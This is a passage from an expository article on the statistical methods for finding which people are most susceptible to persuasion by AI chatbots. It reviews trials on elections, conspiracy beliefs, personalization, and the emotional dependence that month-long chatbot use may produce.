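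Adjusting for the first rating helps with both problems. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, the unexplained standard deviation is 18 points, and the susceptible tenth raises it to 19. A trial needs about 2,800 people per arm to detect that increase, compared with 20,400 without the adjustment. It may need two or three times as many if most people barely move the slider and a few move it far for reasons unrelated to the AI, because such outliers make variances harder to estimate.

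Even a clear difference in variance can have explanations other than people responding differently. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a paper on why people respond differently to diets, lists selective dropout and properties of the measuring scale among them. It recommends treating such differences as screening evidence, which is sensible for AI trials too.

### Why a person's change is not their treatment effect

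People change their ratings even when nobody has tried to persuade them, so a large change after talking to the AI doesn't by itself show that someone is susceptible. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and each person's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, changes in the comparison arm have a standard deviation of 19 points, and about 15% of people there rise by 20 points or more.

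In the AI arm of the one-in-ten example, about 18% of people rise by that much. Fewer than three in ten of them are susceptible, and the others would have moved as far without the AI. Half of the susceptible people fall short of that rise because chance lowered their second rating.

Regression to the mean makes some groups look susceptible when they aren't. An extreme first rating is often partly due to chance, so the second tends to be closer to the average. With an average of 50 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, people who first answer 10 will average 18 the second time, and people who first answer 90 will average 82.

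Now suppose an AI moves everyone up by 3 points. In the comparison arm, people who started at 10 rise by 8 points and those who started at 90 fall by 8. In the AI arm, the same two groups rise by 11 and fall by 5, so the effect is 3 points for both. A researcher who saw only the AI arm might wrongly conclude that the AI wins over opponents and alienates supporters.

In their Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. Among Mark Carney's supporters who had first answered 100, the answer fell by 1.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.3) after they talked to the pro-Carney AI. Among his other supporters, it rose by 5.4 points (3.0 to 7.8). The drop may not mean that the AI discouraged Carney's most committed voters, because people who have answered 100 can only stay there or go down, and Lin and colleagues attribute a similar drop in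 Poland to regression to the mean.

**Ceilings** are harder to deal with because comparing two arms doesn't remove them. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues compared Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI with those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. The pro-Harris AI's advantage in voting likelihood was 5.2 points (2.3 to 8.0) among those who started below 100 and 0.5 points (0.1 to 1.0) among those who started at 100. The second group may have been just as receptive, but they couldn't go above 100, so the AI could raise their average only by preventing some of them from giving a lower answer.

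A ceiling can also create a false difference between groups, such as older and younger people. If older people start near 95 and younger people near 50, an argument that could move anyone by 10 points will appear to work much better on the younger people. Researchers can check for this by having the AI argue the opposite side with other participants, since older people then have more room to move. They can also choose a measure with more room at the top. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues switched to 0–100 sliders for this reason in the second of two experiments on writing stories with an AI (*The As-If Machine*, 2026).

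Whether one group is more susceptible than another can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose an AI doubles everyone's odds of signing a petition. Signing rises from 50% to 67% in a group already inclined to sign, and from 10% to 18% in a reluctant one. The first group's increase is about twice as large in percentage points, but the odds ratio is the same for both. Percentage points matter more to a campaign counting signatures, but the larger increase doesn't show that the first group is easier to persuade.

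### The 16-times rule

If researchers can say in advance which group might be more susceptible, they can test whether the AI affects its members more than other people. This difference is an interaction, like the one between models and prompts in a factorial design, and detecting it can also take 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

Suppose a trial has N people in total, half of them in the AI arm, and ratings have a standard deviation of SD. Each arm's mean comes from N/2 people, so the average effect has a standard error of 2 × SD/√N. To compare men with women, the researchers need four means from N/4 people each, and the four variances add up:

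standard error of the interaction = √(4 × SD² / (N/4)) = 4 × SD/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the trial needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the interaction with the same power as the average effect.

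Andrew Gelman, the statistician who popularized this rule, calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that a trial with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. Significant estimates of the interaction will overstate its size more than threefold on average. A trial that needs 1,570 people per arm to detect a 3-point average effect would need about 25,100 per arm to show that the effect is 3.75 points for one half of the sample and 2.25 for the other.

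The multiple depends heavily on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, and that assumption is a judgement. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, Gelman works through cases where the multiple is 4 or 1. The table applies his reasoning to an average effect of 4 points and adds a case where the effects have opposite signs.

| Effects in the two halves | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
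|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 points | 2 points | 16 times |
| 2 and 6 points | 4 points | 4 times |
| 0 and 8 points | 8 points | The same |
| −4 and 12 points | 16 points | A quarter |

This is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a multiple of about 4, which is right if the interaction is as large as the average effect. For an AI that persuades nearly everyone to some degree, a multiple of 16 is a more realistic starting point. If the AI affects only one group, a trial looking for that group can use far fewer people.

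Unequal group sizes make the estimated difference between the groups' effects (the interaction) less precise. If the groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the sample, the variance of this estimate is proportional to 1 / (p × (1 − p)), so it is 2.8 times as large when one group is a tenth of the sample as when each is half. But if the effect is 20 points in the smaller group and zero in the other, the difference is large enough to detect with about 390 people per arm, including 39 from the smaller group. Detecting the 2-point average effect requires nine times as many people.

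Real markers of susceptibility are unlikely to be that good. Suppose a questionnaire flags a fifth of the sample, including 60% of the susceptible people. The average effect is then 6 points in the flagged group and 1 point in the rest. Detecting this 5-point gap takes about 3,500 people per arm, as many as detecting the overall average effect.

Some researchers try to avoid these demands by testing each group separately. Suppose the effect is 5 points for older people and 3 for younger people, each with a standard error of 2. Only the effect for older people is statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be due to chance. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistake as one reason so many small studies appear to find interactions. The guidelines recommend testing the interaction itself, in subgroups chosen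 before the trial, such as people with different levels of AI literacy.

Gelman also warns against searching for interactions after a trial finds no average effect, because testing many characteristics makes false positives more likely.

### Searching for the group with machine learning

Testing only preregistered groups can miss the susceptible people, because they may share a combination of characteristics that nobody thought of. Researchers can use machine learning to search for such combinations after the trial, but they need safeguards against the winner's curse.

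A causal forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree divides people by their characteristics, for example into those under and over 40, and then divides the resulting groups again. At each step, it looks for a division that makes the estimated effects in the two groups as different as possible. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, describe a version that gives each possible division a score:

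score = share in one group × share in the other × (gap between their effects)²

The score favours splits into groups of similar size. Separating a tenth of the sample from the rest with a 20-point gap scores 36, the same as separating two halves with a 12-point gap. A tree will therefore isolate a small susceptible group only if it differs sharply from the rest.

In most software, each tree uses one part of the data to choose the divisions and another part to estimate the effects. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015), which introduced causal forests, calls this honesty. Like the split samples described earlier, it keeps chance patterns in the first part out of the estimates, but it leaves less data for finding the groups. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to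 match the accuracy of forests without it. Honesty reduced accuracy most when effects varied a lot and the data were plentiful. It worked reasonably well when differences were small or hard to detect, as they usually are in trials of AI influence.

Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered causal forests for their two experiments, which had 1,007 and 894 participants. People wrote a story with an AI about how a policy problem would affect their own life, wrote with the AI about something unrelated, or read an expert's story about the problem. The researchers then tested which characteristics predicted larger effects on how close the problem felt and on policy attitudes. They report nine associations with p-values below 0.05, but only two, both involving familiarity with the topic, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Personal distress predicted a smaller effect in the first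 experiment and a larger one in the second, though these comparisons used different control groups.

In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues also ran forests on their Canadian and Polish data. They called a characteristic important if the forest relied on it more than on the average characteristic. Some characteristics will nearly always pass that test, even if the AI affects everyone equally. The top-ranked characteristic was trust in AI in the Canadian data and age in the Polish data, so these rankings are better treated as ideas for another trial.

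A less ambitious approach is to predict who will respond most and then check whether they do. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, propose the following steps:

1. Split the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a model that predicts each person's effect from characteristics measured before the trial.
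3. Rank the people in the second half by their predicted effect and divide them into groups, such as fifths.
4. Compare the AI arm with the comparison arm within each group.
5. Repeat everything with many random splits and report the median results, with an adjustment for the uncertainty that splitting adds.

The estimates in step 4, called sorted-group effects, stay valid even if the predictions are poor, because the comparison within each group is still randomized. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) doesn't assume that groups with higher predicted effects have higher actual effects. Repeating the splits matters because a researcher who reported only one could keep trying splits until one gave the expected answer.

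How much this method reveals depends on which characteristics the researchers measured. In the one-in-ten example with 3,500 people per arm, the tenth of the second half that the model ranks as most susceptible contains about 177 people per arm. If the model ranked people perfectly, the estimated effect in that group would be 20 points with a standard error of 3.2, and the trial would almost certainly detect it. If only a fifth of the group were susceptible, the effect would be 4 points and the power to detect it about 24%.

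If the sorted groups clearly differ, then the measured characteristics explain at least part of the variation in effects, as *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) points out. If they don't, people may still vary in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, researchers who record only age, education and party can't identify people who are susceptible because they are lonely, unless loneliness is correlated with one of those characteristics.

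Researchers can estimate quantile effects without data on participants' characteristics. For example, they can compare the rating that cuts off the lowest 10% of the AI arm with the corresponding rating in the comparison arm. In an exploratory analysis, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their AI's effects on how close a problem felt were generally concentrated at the lower end of the ratings. They conclude that fewer people in the AI arm felt the problem had very little to do with their lives.

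Comparing the distributions of ratings with and without the AI shows how the distribution changed, but not whose ratings changed. Suppose four people would give ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80 without the AI, and the four ratings with it are 30, 40, 60 and 80. The person at 20 may have risen to 30 while everyone else stayed the same, or that person may have risen to 80 while the person at 80 fell to 30.

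Quantile effects can also make a large effect on a few people look like a small effect on everyone. In the example where the AI moves one person in ten by 20 points, it raises the 10th percentile by 1.3 points, the median by 1.9 and the 90th percentile by 2.8, if no scores are cut off at the ends of the scale.

### Repeated conversations and targeted recruitment

Researchers can learn more about individuals by observing the same person many times. Suppose each person has ten conversations with a persuasive AI and ten neutral ones, with the issues assigned at random. If each rating has an unexplained standard deviation of 18 points, each person's estimated average effect has a standard error of 8 points. In the one-in-ten example, a cut-off at 13 points would select about 80% of the susceptible people and 5% of the rest. Nearly two-thirds of those selected would be susceptible, compared with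 fewer than three in ten when researchers selected people by a single large change.

This would take each participant more than three hours if each conversation lasted ten minutes. It also works only if a person's susceptibility is fairly stable across topics and over time. Someone who is easy to persuade about taxes may not change their mind at all about immigration, and by the tenth conversation people may have learned to resist the AI or stopped paying attention.

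Oversampling is more practical when researchers suspect that a particular group is susceptible. They screen many people with a one-minute questionnaire, invite a disproportionate number from that group, and then randomly assign the participants to arms. If the group is a tenth of the population but half of the sample, about 142 people per arm would be enough to show that its members respond more than others, compared with 390 in a sample that mirrors the population. Finding enough members would mean screening about 1,400 people, but the questionnaire costs far less than a full conversation.

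The unadjusted average from such a trial would be a misleading 10 points in this example, because half of the participants are susceptible, compared with a tenth of the population. Researchers can recover the 2-point population average by weighting each group by its share of the population, but the standard error would then be about 28% larger than in an ordinary sample of the same size.

Screening becomes expensive when the group is very small. Researchers would have to screen about 72,000 people to find the 72 needed for a two-arm trial of a group that makes up one in a thousand. Research on rare severe harm therefore also needs other kinds of evidence, such as usage records and case reports.

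## What trials have found about who is most affected

Trials that have looked for susceptible people have repeatedly found that views tend to shift more among people who trust AI and among people who start out opposed to the AI's position. Most of this evidence is exploratory, meaning that researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and few trials had enough people to compare groups precisely.

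### Supporters, opponents and personal traits in the election experiments

Lin and colleagues preregistered a test of whether the AI's effect depended on which candidate people preferred at the start. In the US trial, which had 1,259 Harris supporters and 1,047 Trump supporters, the effect was larger for people who favoured Trump. The gap between the two opposing AIs was about 2.1 points for people one standard deviation towards Harris and 3.7 points for people one standard deviation towards Trump (p = 0.04). The same test in Canada, with 1,530 people, was inconclusive.

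They also planned separate analyses of people with strong views on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure. The AI moved 99 strong opponents 14.8 points towards support and 209 strong supporters 5.6 points towards opposition. The difference of 9.3 points has an interval from about 0 to 19, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Both groups started near one end of the scale and could move almost its whole length, so a lack of room can't explain the difference. But the opponents heard arguments for legalization and the supporters heard arguments against it, so the opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the arguments for legalization may have been better.

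Lin and colleagues' search for personal traits linked to larger or smaller effects was exploratory. For the Canadian trial, they fitted a causal forest using 19 characteristics of the 766 people who had the standard conversation. These included age, income, education, religion, political views, interest in politics, trust in AI and everyday use of AI. They used nearly the same list for the Polish trial and did not fit a forest for the US trial. People who trusted AI more had larger predicted effects in Canada, and older people had smaller ones in Poland.

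Lin and colleagues trained each forest on part of the data and estimated the effects on the rest. They then plotted how the estimates changed with one characteristic while holding the others at their medians. Holding back data guards against chance patterns, but they don't report the more direct check described in the previous section, sorting the held-out people by predicted effect and comparing the arms within each group. They also give no overall figure for how much the effects varied.

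The Canadian trial was too small for that check to reliably detect even large differences between people. Its published regression implies that individual ratings had an unexplained standard deviation of about 18 points. If half of the 766 people were held out, each quarter of that half would have about 48 people per arm. The minimum detectable difference between the most and least susceptible quarters would then be about 14 points, which is larger than the average gap of 10 points between the opposing AIs.

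### Who moved most on conspiracy theories

A larger search for who is most affected gives better evidence about trust in AI. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. The experiments had no arm without persuasion, so the main measure of influence is the swing, the gap in belief between people who heard the case for their theory and those who heard the case against it.

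In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues pooled the experiments and used a causal forest to estimate how the swing varied across participants. The estimated swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter and 39.1 points in the most movable. A test for systematic variation gave a p-value below 0.001.

Of people's characteristics, trust in AI was the strongest predictor of the swing, which was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust. It was 4.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation in how often people used AI. Frequent users may have learned where AI goes wrong, although the analysis can't establish that. More educated people had slightly smaller swings (p = 0.042), but Costello and colleagues examined at least ten characteristics, and this result wouldn't survive a Bonferroni correction. Political views, religiosity, race and age had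 no reliable association with the swing.

The researchers randomly assigned which direction the AI argued, so the swing reflects the AI's influence. The comparison between trusting and distrusting people is observational, because the researchers did not assign levels of trust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* comes closer to a causal test of trust. Its researchers randomly assigned some people to see messages saying that the AI was politically biased, and these messages made the AI less persuasive.

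Some of the variation may come from the theories rather than the people. The swing was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, almost the same range as between the most and least movable quarters. Since participants chose their own theories, someone who looks easy to move may just have picked one on which the AI had more convincing material. The four experiments also used different models and instructions, which could add to the apparent variation between people if the forest didn't fully account for them.

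These effects are too large to have come from only a few people. Nobody's belief can move by more than 100 points, so an average effect of 17.5 points in the least movable quarter means the AI affected at least 18% of the people in that group. An average effect of 2 points, by contrast, could come entirely from one person in fifty.

Average effects can be similar even when the pattern of individual changes differs. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. But when Costello and colleagues looked at the full distribution, they found that 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. They suggest that arguments for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while arguments against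 it led a smaller number to abandon it.

The scale explains part of this difference. First ratings averaged 55, with a standard deviation of about 11. If they followed a bell curve, about 91% of people started high enough to fall by 40 points, but only 67% started low enough to rise by 40. Among people with enough room to move that far, about 18% would have fallen by 40 points and 10% would have risen by 40, which is a narrower but still substantial gap.

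### Do opponents move more, or just have more room?

Nearly everyone in the conspiracy experiments started near the middle of the scale, but starting opinions vary widely in most trials of political persuasion, and people who initially disagree with the AI usually move further towards its position than others do. In the *Levers* trials, the average effect on initial opponents was about 1.6 times the average effect on all participants, and the ratio was similar for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. Hackenburg and colleagues don't describe this comparison as preregistered, so it is safer to treat it as exploratory.

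Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because it raises low ratings in the control group too. A lack of room at the top of the scale could explain it in either of two ways. People with high ratings may hit the ceiling described in the previous section, or the AI may move everyone the same fraction of the distance to full agreement. If that fraction is a fifth, a person at 30 moves by 14 points and a person at 80 moves by 4.

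To see how much each could explain, suppose that first ratings follow a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 27, cut off at 0 and 100. About 36% of people then start below 50. These opponents start at 32 on average, so they have 68 points of room to rise, compared with 41 for the whole sample.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect on everyone | 9.4 | 15.9 |
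| Measured effect on initial opponents | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Effect on everyone if only a hard limit held supporters back | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Effect on opponents if movement were proportional to room | 15.7 | 26.5 |

A hard limit at 100 would explain less than half of the difference. If supporters moved as far as opponents unless they reached 100 first, the average effect on everyone would be 13.4 points, well above the 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Proportional movement fits both columns almost exactly, though this is partly luck because the fit depends on the assumed starting ratings. The 26.5 figure is also uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, because on the same assumptions it comes from only about 180 opponents.

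If movement is proportional, whether opponents are more susceptible depends on how susceptibility is defined, because they move further in points but close the same share of the distance as everyone else. Proportional movement may have a psychological cause rather than be a quirk of the scale. People who already support a policy have probably heard some of the reasons for it, so the AI has less to tell them.

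The size of the effect matters more when the question is which side people end up on. Under the same assumptions, a typical conversation would move an average opponent from 32 to 47, which is still slightly opposed. One of the most persuasive conversations would move the same person to about 58, which is on the AI's side.

### What the small gain from personalization means

If different people needed very different arguments, an AI that knew something about each person should be much more persuasive than one that didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. In study 1, they added each participant's first rating, and their written explanation of it, to the AI's prompt. In study 2, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with personal details, including age, education, party and trust in AI. In studies 2 and 3, they also gave such details to the reward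 model that chose between possible replies.

On average, personal information added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), less than 5% of the typical effect. No method added more than 1 point in any study. The estimate is precise because it combines many randomized comparisons, so a large average benefit from these methods is very unlikely.

People may still differ in how persuadable they are. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, could each hear argument A or argument B. The table gives the effect of each argument in two invented cases.

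| | Anna, A | Anna, B | Ben, A | Ben, B | Average if arguments are random | Average if each hears the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is easier to persuade | 2 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| They need different arguments | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

In the first case, Ben is nine times as persuadable as Anna, but personalization gains nothing because the arguments that work best on Anna also work best on Ben. In the second case, they are equally persuadable, and personalization gains 4 points because different arguments work best on each of them. The small gain in the *Levers* trials is therefore evidence against large differences in which arguments work best on each person, but it provides little evidence about differences in how persuadable people are overall.

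Even that evidence is limited by what the AI could infer. Suppose it can choose among eight arguments, and their fit to a particular person varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. An AI that always picked the best argument would gain about 4.3 points. If its guesses had a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, it would gain 0.43 points, the same as in the trials. Age, party and a short written explanation may just be poor guides to what would convince someone.

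The comparison group also got some personalization, because every AI could read the participant's replies and respond to their objections. The 0.43 points measure what advance information about the participant adds to that. Advance information might add more to a single message, since the writer can't hear the reader's objections.

A campaign with personal data could gain more by choosing whom to contact than by personalizing its messages. In the pooled conspiracy experiments, the swing among the most movable quarter of participants was nearly 40% larger than the average. That advantage comes from an exploratory analysis and would probably shrink in a new sample, but even a quarter of that advantage would exceed the proportional gain from personalization in the *Levers* trials.

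### When people report their own susceptibility

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about susceptible people. It introduced Talk2AI, a project in Italy in which people talked to the same AI once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed a single topic throughout, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they answered questions about their personality, their trust in AI and their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy demanding thinking.

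People reported larger changes of opinion if they trusted AI or were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition. Trust was the strongest of these predictors. Age was not an important predictor, which matches the conspiracy experiments but not the forest analysis in the Polish study.

The design doesn't support the word "only" in the title, or even the claim that the AI persuaded these people. Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four models, but everyone talked to an AI about their topic. Without a group that did something else, the study can't measure the effect of talking to an AI or compare it between types of people.

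The outcome was also people's own estimate of how much the conversation had changed their views, rather than the difference between two ratings of the same opinion. Someone who trusts AI may be quicker to credit it with changing their mind, and an agreeable person may be more willing to say a conversation partner had a point. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating the answer as a sense of having been influenced rather than a measure of lasting belief change. When they asked people to rate the strength of their initial arguments, those who started out highly convinced mostly remained so.

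Participants who reported a lot of opinion change in one week tended to do so in other weeks. In one statistical model, measured traits and features of the conversations explained 17% of the variance in reported change, and adding each person's usual level of response raised this to 55%. Those who consistently reported more change may have been more susceptible, or they may just have favoured the upper end of the slider.

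A random forest explained 34% of the variance, twice as much as the measured traits and features did in the first model. The forest may have done better because it captures more complicated patterns. But the data contain four conversations from each person, and Carrillo and colleagues don't mention keeping all four together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, the forest could identify a person from details such as age and household size and predict that person's usual answer, and it would be less accurate for new people.

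The final sample was also selective. The researchers invited 2,545 people, chosen to represent Italian adults aged 18 to 69. Only 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 of them (30% of those invited) passed quality checks. Many people who dislike talking to AI probably dropped out or never started, so the results provide little evidence about them.

The finding on trust is more credible than the findings on personality because the Canadian election trial and the conspiracy experiments, both randomized, also support it. Talk2AI's findings on agreeableness, extraversion and need for cognition are ideas to test in another trial. Researchers could measure these traits first, then randomly assign people to talk with an AI that argues for a position or to chat about something else.

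### Does research on human political messages carry over?

Researchers have studied human-written political messages for much longer, and have generally found that the effects vary little from person to person. In 59 experiments published in 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The average effects were small, and similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The researchers concluded that large effects in opposite directions were not cancelling out. Hewitt and Tappin, who later worked on *Levers*, have also found limited variation between people.

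There are good reasons to expect the same of AI. A chatbot that argues about policy uses much the same material as a campaign, and it seems to persuade mostly by supplying information, which can be useful to many kinds of people. People on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction when they read the same facts. The small gain from personalization is consistent with this, as is the lack of any reliable link between the size of the effect and politics, age, race or religiosity in the conspiracy experiments. In the Canadian election trial, the AIs' effects on vote choice didn't differ detectably between Carney's supporters and Poilievre's, although the intervals were wide.

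Advertisements may seem to affect everyone about equally partly because their effects are small. In the conspiracy experiments, the least movable quarter of people shifted by about 0.6 times the average, and the most movable quarter by about 1.4 times. If an advertisement moved people by 1 point on average, the same proportional variation would mean effects of 0.6 and 1.4 points. If ratings had an unexplained standard deviation of 18 points, researchers would need well over 100,000 people to detect that difference, even if they could sort people perfectly by how movable they are. An experiment with 34,000 people could easily miss it. Conversations with AI have larger average effects, so the same proportional variation would produce larger differences between people.

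Conversation could also create differences between people that an advertisement can't. Everyone who watches an advertisement sees the same 30 seconds, but in a conversation one person can ask ten questions and get detailed answers while another types a few words and leaves. An AI that adapts can also keep using whatever seems to work on a particular person. But adapting might make the effects more alike if it lets the AI find a good argument for people whom a standard message would have left unmoved. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to a fixed message or a conversation and checking whether the effects vary more in the conversation group.

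### People missing from the samples

All these results describe people who agreed to take part. In the published peer reviews of the election experiments by Lin, Rand and their co-authors, one referee pointed out that people who choose to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than most people. Another raised a similar concern about those who stay until the end. If they are right, the average effect in a trial is larger than it would be among all voters.

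The most vulnerable people may be missing for other reasons. Someone who is severely depressed, confused or in crisis is less likely to sign up for paid surveys. Participants in the *Levers* trials also had to be fluent in English and pass a writing test, which improves the data but could exclude some of the people an AI would affect most. A trial can therefore underestimate how badly a few people could be affected, even if it overestimates the average effect on the population.

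Most samples also come from a few rich countries. The DeepMind study included India but didn't test whether the AI's effect differed between countries.

Even a representative sample would contain very few people from a rare group. The *Levers* trials counted 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 different people because many took part more than once. If one person in a thousand were extremely vulnerable, the trials would have included about 42 such people, spread over dozens of combinations of model and prompt. An effect of 50 points on each of them would raise the overall average by 0.05 points. The researchers would not find them through subgroup analyses without having measured the characteristic that set them apart, and even then, most combinations would include one such person or none.

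## Longer trials, usage records and case reports

Most of the trials described so far measured people's views within minutes of a single conversation. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it or reinforces their delusions, it probably does so over weeks, and it may affect so few people that a typical trial would include none of them. Researchers have looked for these harms in month-long trials, companies' usage records and reports on individual patients.

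### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people in the US to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have one of three types of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

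Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts someone's life). In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions among the 981 people they analysed. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

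The null result is fairly informative about average differences between these versions of ChatGPT. Loneliness scores ran from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If first and last scores correlated at 0.8, the minimum detectable effect for a comparison of two modes with about 327 people each was 0.10 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, possibly because of the season.

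The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people in the voice conditions ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. That analysis adjusted for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned mode had changed. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text 4.4. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matched text users who were unusually keen on the chatbot with typical voice users. If keener people tend to be lonelier, this adjustment makes text look harmful even when the mode makes no difference.

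The published p-values were also suspiciously small. A difference of 0.04 points in loneliness had a p-value of 0.005, which would require a correlation of about 0.97 between scores taken a month apart. Few psychological questionnaires are that stable, so the standard errors were probably too small.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The researchers excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, barely used the chatbot or didn't keep to their assigned mode. Anyone who stopped because the conversations upset them would be missing from the results.

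### Why time spent can't be read as a cause

In the March analysis, each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points more loneliness. Participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use could have caused these outcomes, resulted from them or shared a cause with them. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study doesn't remove the effect of a breakup that happens later.

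The random assignment of voice and text provides a weak check on whether time with the chatbot increases dependence. The expressive voice added almost two minutes a day, so if time increases dependence, the voice should have increased it too, unless it also had an opposite effect of its own. If daily time had a standard deviation of three minutes and the whole association was causal, the extra time would have raised dependence by about 0.06 points. The trial had only about 30% power to detect that, assuming dependence scores had a correlation of 0.7 over the month. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with time being either harmful or harmless.

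To find out, researchers would have to assign how much time participants can spend with the AI, for example by giving a random half of them a daily limit. Comparing everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the limit, would show the effect of setting a limit.

Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more. Earlier trials linked trust to larger persuasive effects, but here the researchers measured trust at the end of the month, so it could have resulted from growing attachment.

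### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a model warmer when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. They randomly assigned UK adults to one of five strengths, from cold and formal to warm and personal, and to either emotional topics or political debates. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 began the conversations, which took 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who began finished the four weeks, with no sign that dropout differed between arms.

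In the main comparison, people who talked to a warm version were 6.0 points sadder than those who talked to a cold one, on a 0–100 scale, when each week's conversations ended. They also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). Their emotional health, a score combining wellbeing, depression and anxiety, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05).

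A single session would have overstated the warm versions' lasting appeal. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. In a separate trial by the same researchers, 1,506 people had just one session. A month later, the warm versions had increased the likelihood of seeking AI companionship by only 1.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the difference between this effect and the 5.8 points after daily use has a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence that repetition matters is only suggestive.

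People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). They were no worse off than people in the single-session trial, although that comparison was not randomized. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time away from more helpful activities.

The interval for emotional health is narrow for this field, but it is still consistent with serious harm to a few people. If the warm versions lowered the emotional health of one person in forty by two standard deviations and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is at the edge of the interval.

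Kirk and colleagues did look for such people, by estimating whether each participant's liking for the chatbot rose or fell over the month. They did the same for "wanting", measured by sadness when the conversations ended. They found that 23.0% of participants came to like the chatbot less but want it more, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming.

This doesn't mean that 23% of people became dependent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise counts the same as a large one. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two had been unrelated, 28% would have shown both changes by chance, which is more than the 23% who did.

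The comparison between arms is better evidence because it is randomized. The warm versions produced one more person with this pattern for every 23 users (4.3 percentage points), but the published p-value implies an interval from about zero to 9 points. The rate was 9 points higher (roughly 3 to 15) for warm versions with emotional topics than for cold versions with political ones. These differences could come from a slight shift in many people's trends just as easily as from a large change in a few people.

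### What OpenAI's weekly shares count

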